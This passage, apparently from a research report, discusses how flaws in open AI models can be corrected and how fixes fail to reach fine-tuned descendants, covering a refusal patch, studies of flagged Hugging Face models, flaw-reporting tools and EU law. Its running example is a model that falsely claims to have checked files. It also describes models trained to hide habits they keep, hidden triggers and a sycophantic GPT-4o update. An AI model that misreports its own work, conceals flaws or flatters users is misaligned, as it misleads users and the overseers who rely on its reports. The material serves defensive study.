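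A simpler option in the same experiment was to train repeatedly on fewer answers. A model trained 16 times on 1,000 answers preferred the animal in 2 per cent of replies, compared with 34 per cent for one trained once on 16,000 answers, and it was no worse at mathematics. A preference for an animal is a very mild flaw, however, and the researchers are unsure whether either result would hold for more complex traits.

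### When should a parent's correction work in its child?

The laboratory can save its descendants most of this work if its correction also works in them. Call the correction c, the difference between the weights of B2 and B, and add it to F. Since F is B plus its task vector τ,

F + c = B + τ + c = B2 + τ

Adding the laboratory's correction to F therefore gives exactly the same model as adding F's fine-tuning to B2, and neither method requires the doctors' letters. If F is an adapter, the company only has to attach it to B2.

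Whether the correction still works depends on how τ and c interact. Let f again be the log-odds of a false claim, and let g be its slopes at B. A more accurate approximation than the earlier one also includes a table H, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. The correction then changes the log-odds by

in B: g · c + ½ c · Hc

in F: g · c + ½ c · Hc + τ · Hc

The two differ only by τ · Hc. The correction carries over if this term is small, meaning that fine-tuning has barely changed how strongly the correction acts on the flaw. The term tends to be small when the fine-tuning and the correction both make small changes, or when they affect separate parts of the model's behaviour.

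An example with two weights, u and v, shows how the correction can fail. Suppose a model's log-odds of making a false claim are 2.2 − 6uv. B has u = 0 and v = 1, so it makes false claims 90 per cent of the time. The correction raises u to 1, which lowers the log-odds to −3.8 and the rate to 2 per cent. F's fine-tuning lowered v to 0.3. Because u is 0, F also makes false claims 90 per cent of the time, and no test before the correction would have distinguished it from B. The same correction lowers F's log-odds only to 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, so it still makes false claims 60 per cent of the time.

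The correction can also do too much. If F's training had already removed the habit, lowering its log-odds by another 6 could make F unlikely to say that it has checked something even when it has. Adding c could also damage F's skills through their own interaction terms, so the company has to test the corrected F for both problems.

### A patch for refusals, tested on public models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether a repair taken from a parent works in children that other people made. They wanted to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened. First, they ran the chat-trained parent on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted its average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. They did this at each layer and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v. Then they changed each table of weights W that writes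 to the residual stream by

ΔW = λ v (v · W)

This makes W write more strongly along v. If λ is 0.2 and W would have added 0.50 along v for some input, it now adds 0.60. The change is small enough to share as a LoRA adapter, and the user can remove it. It requires no training, and finding v took one or two minutes on a single processor for models with 1 to 2 billion weights.

The researchers chose well-documented models from Hugging Face, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Eight were from the Llama-3.2-1B family, although one of these was the parent's pretrained-only version, and four were descendants of Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers also tested four descendants each of a larger Llama model and a larger Qwen model. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts to give each model four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table shows the average change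 in points after attaching the patch.

| Family | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

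Refusals of harmful requests improved in all four families. In the small Llama family they ended up above the parent's level, at 59.3 compared with 55.8. But the patched models also refused more harmless requests, and this increase was largest in the two larger families. A hospital might not accept more of these refusals from a model that already hesitates to discuss overdoses.

The patch also made three of the small Llama models worse, which the averages don't show. These models lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the four-score average. Two of them had scored better than the parent before the patch, so they had little to recover. When different harmless prompts were used to find the direction, one of the three gained 0.5 points instead of losing 1.8, so the patch may be easy to improve.

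Fine-tuning had turned the models' refusal directions by very different amounts. In the small Llama family, the cosine between parent and child ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. The cosine alone doesn't show whether a correction will carry over. One model with a low cosine gained 6.5 points on average from the patch, while another whose direction had barely moved (cosine close to 1) gained 0.1. The company would therefore have to attach the patch and test the result.

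In the same study, Han and Takahashi also tested RESTA, an earlier method that is closer to adding c. RESTA trains a copy of the parent to be unsafe, then subtracts the copy's weights from the parent's to get a difference that represents safety. They added half of that difference to each of the eight small Llama models. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 5.9 points and acceptance of harmless ones by 1.6, and the average gain of 2.3 equalled that of their own patch. A third method, SafetyLock, which steers the model while it runs, improved refusals by about as much but cut acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points.

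Differences of a few points are uncertain. Three AI judges scored the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of items. When only one judge scored the same answers, the safety gain in the small models sometimes became a loss. The researchers took the prompts for finding the direction and for testing from the same benchmarks, and did not test the patched models against attackers who adapt to the patch. The parent in the small Llama family scored only 16.9 for knowledge and reasoning, so a loss of skill would hardly have shown there.

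### What a patch for refusals cannot fix

These experiments restored a good disposition that the parent had and the children had partly lost. The laboratory has the opposite problem. The unwanted habit is in B itself, so a direction taken from B would include it. The correction has to come from B2, and B2 has to behave better than B in the situations where F is used.

Refusals are also relatively easy to isolate, because the parent responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts and anyone can collect examples of each. Lying is harder, because a request to summarise a patient's file looks the same whether or not the model will lie about checking it. To find a direction for lying, the laboratory would have to compare honest and dishonest answers to the same request, and it can do that only when it can establish what the model checked.

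A conditional flaw is harder still to test for and repair. If F makes false claims only when a particular cue appears, and nobody knows the cue, the prompts used to build and test a correction won't include it. The patched model would pass the test and keep the flaw. Han and Takahashi aim their patch at refusals that weaken during ordinary fine-tuning and leave hidden triggers to other methods.

A repair can also teach a model to hide a flaw. Training stopped the AuditBench models from admitting their habits but left the habits in place. If the laboratory corrected B by rewarding it for saying that it never makes false claims, B2 might say so while still making them, and adding c to F could pass on the denial. After any repair, the company should compare what F claims to have checked with a log of the files it opened.

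## What happens after a flaw in a widely copied model is announced?

Suppose the laboratory has trained B2 and found a correction that also works in the medical company's model F. It publishes both, along with a description of B's tendency to claim to have checked things. Any repair then depends on people outside the laboratory, most of whom it cannot name. The closest case that has been measured is that of unsafe model files, where researchers can count how many people kept using a model after a public list warned about it.

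### Flagged models that stay in use

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from the security company Protect AI's public list of Hugging Face models that its scanner had flagged. In January 2026 the list held 16,977 models. The scanner looks for files that can run hidden code when loaded, unsafe operations that run while the model works, and backdoors built into the network's design. The researchers searched for the models' names in open-source code on GitHub. They also looked for models tagged as fine-tunes of the flagged ones, and for uses in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

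Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22 per cent) appeared in the code of 5,040 projects. Other people had built 419 fine-tunes from 136 of them, and 657 of the models appeared in 1,239 Spaces. Some of the projects also publish software packages, mostly bundles that contain a program and everything it needs to run, so a flagged model can reach people who never chose it.

One small sentiment classifier, downloaded more than 655,000 times, shows how far a flaw in a single model could reach. The scanner flagged it because its file format allows code to run on loading. Its name appeared in 449 projects and 82 Spaces, and five projects bundled a copy. Of its 24 fine-tunes, only four had moved to safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no program code. Hugging Face's scanners had never checked most of the 24, although several did trigger warnings. A fine-tune's maker normally saves the weights in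 a new file, so keeping the old format doesn't prove that hidden code was passed on, and Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the fault may have spread.

The totals are also uncertain. A name in a project's code does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the flagged model named most often is one that Hugging Face publishes for automatic software tests. The scanner can also be wrong. But the search missed private code and names that a program assembles while running, so the researchers think they undercounted. They counted only once, so they can't tell how many projects dropped a model after the warning appeared.

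The code that loads these models suggests why warnings have so little effect. For 289 of the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places where projects loaded the model in a way that exposed them to the fault the scanner had reported. In 272 of these places, the loading function had no safeguard against hidden code, and in another 261 the programmer had left the safeguard out or switched it off. None of the recurring code patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether its file was intact.

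The warning appears on the model's page, which a programmer using the model may not have visited since copying the model's name into their code. Ordinary software has tools that compare a project's components with a database of known faults and alert its developers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, equivalent tools for AI models are missing or immature.

### When the fix is free and ready

Model owners often ignore even a ready-made repair. Hugging Face runs a tool that converts a model's file to safetensors and proposes the new file to the model's owner, who only has to accept it. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, collected 43,596 of these proposals, up to August 2024. Owners had accepted 13.9 per cent and left 83.5 per cent unanswered. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent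 in 2024, so it may have risen further since.

Some owners had good reasons to hesitate. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so the proposal may come from a stranger. A few owners reported that the new file would not load or that the model performed worse, and others wanted to test it first. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer published a way to hijack the conversion service itself. The laboratory would face the same suspicion if it sent corrected weights to the owners of B's descendants, because a channel for repairing thousands of models could also be used to insert backdoors in them.

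Accepting the new file did not delete the old one. In a smaller group of older models that their owners still maintained, Casey and colleagues found that 98.7 per cent of those that adopted safetensors kept the unsafe file beside it. Any program that requests the old file by name still gets it.

### The steps between an announcement and a repaired copy

A descendant loses the flaw only if several things happen in turn. The table follows 1,000 descendants of B that all make false claims. The percentages are invented for illustration, and each applies only to the descendants that passed every step above it.

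| Step | Chance of success | Descendants remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifies the model as a descendant of B | 80% | 800 |
| The warning reaches its owner | 75% | 600 |
| The owner's tests detect the flaw | 90% | 540 |
| A fix exists that works in this model | 80% | 432 |
| The owner applies the fix | 50% | 216 |
| Users move to the repaired version | 75% | 162 |

Although every step succeeds at least half the time, 838 of the 1,000 models in use still have the flaw. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, 53 per cent of the descendants would be repaired (0.9⁶). Repairing 90 per cent of them would require a success rate of about 98.3 per cent at every step. The assumption that half of the owners apply the fix is also higher than the acceptance rate for Hugging Face's tool, which was 30.6 per cent in 2024. At that rate, only about 99 descendants would be repaired.

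Measuring each step separately and multiplying the success rates would underestimate how many owners complete every step, because the same owners tend to do well at several steps. An owner who records a model's parent probably also reads messages and installs updates. If half of the owners succeed at each of two steps, and it is the same half both times, then half complete both, whereas multiplying the rates would give a quarter.

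If the maker of a grandchild model has to wait for a repaired parent before rebuilding it, both models have to go through all the steps, and the grandchild's chance of being repaired falls to about 2.6 per cent (0.162²). The laboratory could avoid this delay by offering a correction that owners can add directly to any descendant. That would not help the start-up's student S, which contains none of B's weights.

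Counting models also gives a private experiment the same weight as a hospital system. In the sentiment example, the 24 fine-tunes had 11,925 downloads between them, less than 2 per cent of the original's total. If downloads roughly track use, most of the people at risk were using the original, whose owner could at least put a warning on its page. The laboratory should therefore start with B's own page and the few most popular models descended from B.

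### Why a disposition is harder to repair than a file

A scanner can find an unsafe file without running the model, and a single conversion tool can fix nearly all such files in the same way, but B's habit can't be found or fixed in these ways.

Finding descendants that lack a tag naming their parent model takes a provenance test, and each owner then has to test for the learned habit before and after applying a correction. Only the last two steps, persuading owners to act and users to switch, look about as difficult for a flaw in a file as for a learned habit. The response to Hugging Face's tool suggests that these two steps alone can prevent most repairs.

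### Where an outsider could report the flaw

Someone outside the laboratory may discover B's habit first and have to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accept reports only about the company's own products. The other eight accept reports about any system, but some limit the type of problem. For example, a form for security incidents may have no place to report a model whose output includes false claims that it has read a file. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields and use different categories, so a report written for one usually has to be rewritten for another.

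Eight of the 12 reporting systems involve some coordination with other organisations after a report arrives. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw. The person who found the flaw usually has to notify everyone affected.

FLARE-AI is a tool that researchers built for reporting flaws in AI systems. The reporter fills in one form with six required fields, and the program turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read. The reporter can then send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. If the report names a model, the program adds that model's developer to the list of recipients. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the tool. The researchers tried early versions with security specialists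 but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

A report about B would therefore reach the laboratory but not the medical company, because the program has no information that F came from B. Longpre and colleagues leave the study of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues followed an announced disposition from a base model into its fine-tunes, so neither study measured how often such a warning arrives.

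Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding machine-readable records of known faults, which model-sharing sites could pass down from parent to child. A site could then notify the owner of every model tagged as a descendant of B. They also propose that the download function show a warning when a program requests a flagged model, which would reach programmers who never look at the model's page. Both ideas would work for a disposition as well as a file fault, if someone had recorded it. Neither would reach a descendant whose maker left out the parent tag or renamed the model.

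Announcing a flaw is risky when attackers can exploit it. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target, so FLARE-AI stores no reports itself. People who find software flaws usually tell the developer privately and publish once a fix is available. That helps less with an open model, because most copies will still be unrepaired on the day of publication. Early publicity is probably better for B's habit, because a hospital that knows about the false claims can have staff check the files themselves, even if nobody ever repairs F.

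### What European law requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

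As a rough criterion, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If B meets this criterion, the laboratory is its provider. Uploading B to Hugging Face does not make the site the provider.

Under the Act, the laboratory must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build B into their products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is on the market. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so B and B2 would probably count as one model. A newly discovered tendency to make false claims seems to be a limitation that belongs in the updated documentation,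 although the Commission's list of contents mainly covers matters such as intended tasks, formats and training data.

Open release removes part of this duty. A provider is exempt from both kinds of documentation if the model is free of charge, its weights and basic information are public, and its licence lets anyone use, change and pass it on. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires special permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The copyright policy and training summary are still required, but neither would include a warning about B's behaviour.

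The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, whether or not the weights are public. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They may not have to report a flaw that has not yet caused a serious incident.

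People who modify a model have few duties under this part of the Act. The European Commission considers a modifier the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation. The heaviest fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, about 600 times too few to reach that threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, and a modifier who does reach it has to document only the modification.

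The medical company would therefore not become the provider of F as a model. If it sells an assistant built on F, it may still be the provider of an AI system and have separate duties under the Act. The hobbyist's merge took very little computation, so M presumably also falls far below the threshold. The start-up changed the weights of an unrelated model and used F only as a source of text, so it isn't clear that it modified F or B in the Commission's sense.

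Developers of a model and its derivatives have no clear duty to tell one another about flaws found later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists duties to inform companies that integrate a model and to report incidents to the authorities, but no duty to warn the owners of fine-tunes. Ordinary open models are exempt from the closest duty, which is to keep integrators informed. The FAQ covers only the AI Act, however, so a contract or liability law could still create a duty to warn.

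These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Does public access make up for copies nobody can recall?

People who favour open release can point out that a flaw must be found before anyone can repair it, and that outsiders find flaws a developer misses. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Public weights also allow research that a closed model rules out. For instance, outsiders cannot repeat Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini, but an independent researcher cheaply ran similar ones on open models.

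Open weights also let people other than the developer repair a flaw. Han and Takahashi built a patch for models descended from Meta's and Alibaba's without either company's help. A hospital that runs F on its own machines can fix the flaw right away if it has the skill. Users of a closed model have to wait for the developer, who may consider the flaw unimportant or go out of business.

The argument against open release is that these repairs reach only the owners who choose to apply them. When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, the fix did not depend on thousands of owners reading a message, and outside testers had found the flaw without the weights. Casper and colleagues add that users of an open model can remove any filter its developer supplies, and that nobody can monitor how people use the copies. If a flaw makes a model useful for crime, the owners who want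 to exploit it would ignore the fix or look for an unrepaired copy.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the chance that someone finds the flaw within a year if the weights are public, and q the chance if they are not. Let r be the share of copies that get repaired after an open model's flaw becomes known. If a closed developer fixes every flaw it learns of, for all its users, open release leaves fewer people exposed only when

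p × r > q

With r at 0.162, as in the table, the closed model's flaw would have to be less than about a sixth as likely to come to light. That seems unlikely for a flaw that shows up in ordinary use, such as flattery, but more plausible for one that only examining the weights would reveal.

Warned owners can protect themselves without completing the repair, which changes the result. In the table, 438 of the 600 owners who receive the warning never complete the repair. If half of those 438 guard against the flaw in some other way, for instance by checking F's claims by hand, the share of protected copies rises from 16 to 38 per cent. The closed model's flaw would then only need to be less than about two fifths as likely to be discovered.

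The formula is also too favorable to closed developers because it assumes that they act on everything they learn and that their models have no descendants. If a competitor has already trained a student on a closed model's answers, the student keeps any habits it picked up, even after the developer rolls back the teacher.

Developers can delay choosing between the two. In a staged release, which Casper and colleagues list among the open technical problems, a developer first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later. If B's laboratory had done this, users might have caught the false claims while the laboratory could still replace the model for everyone. Limited access would not have revealed how the doctors' letters later affected the habit in F.
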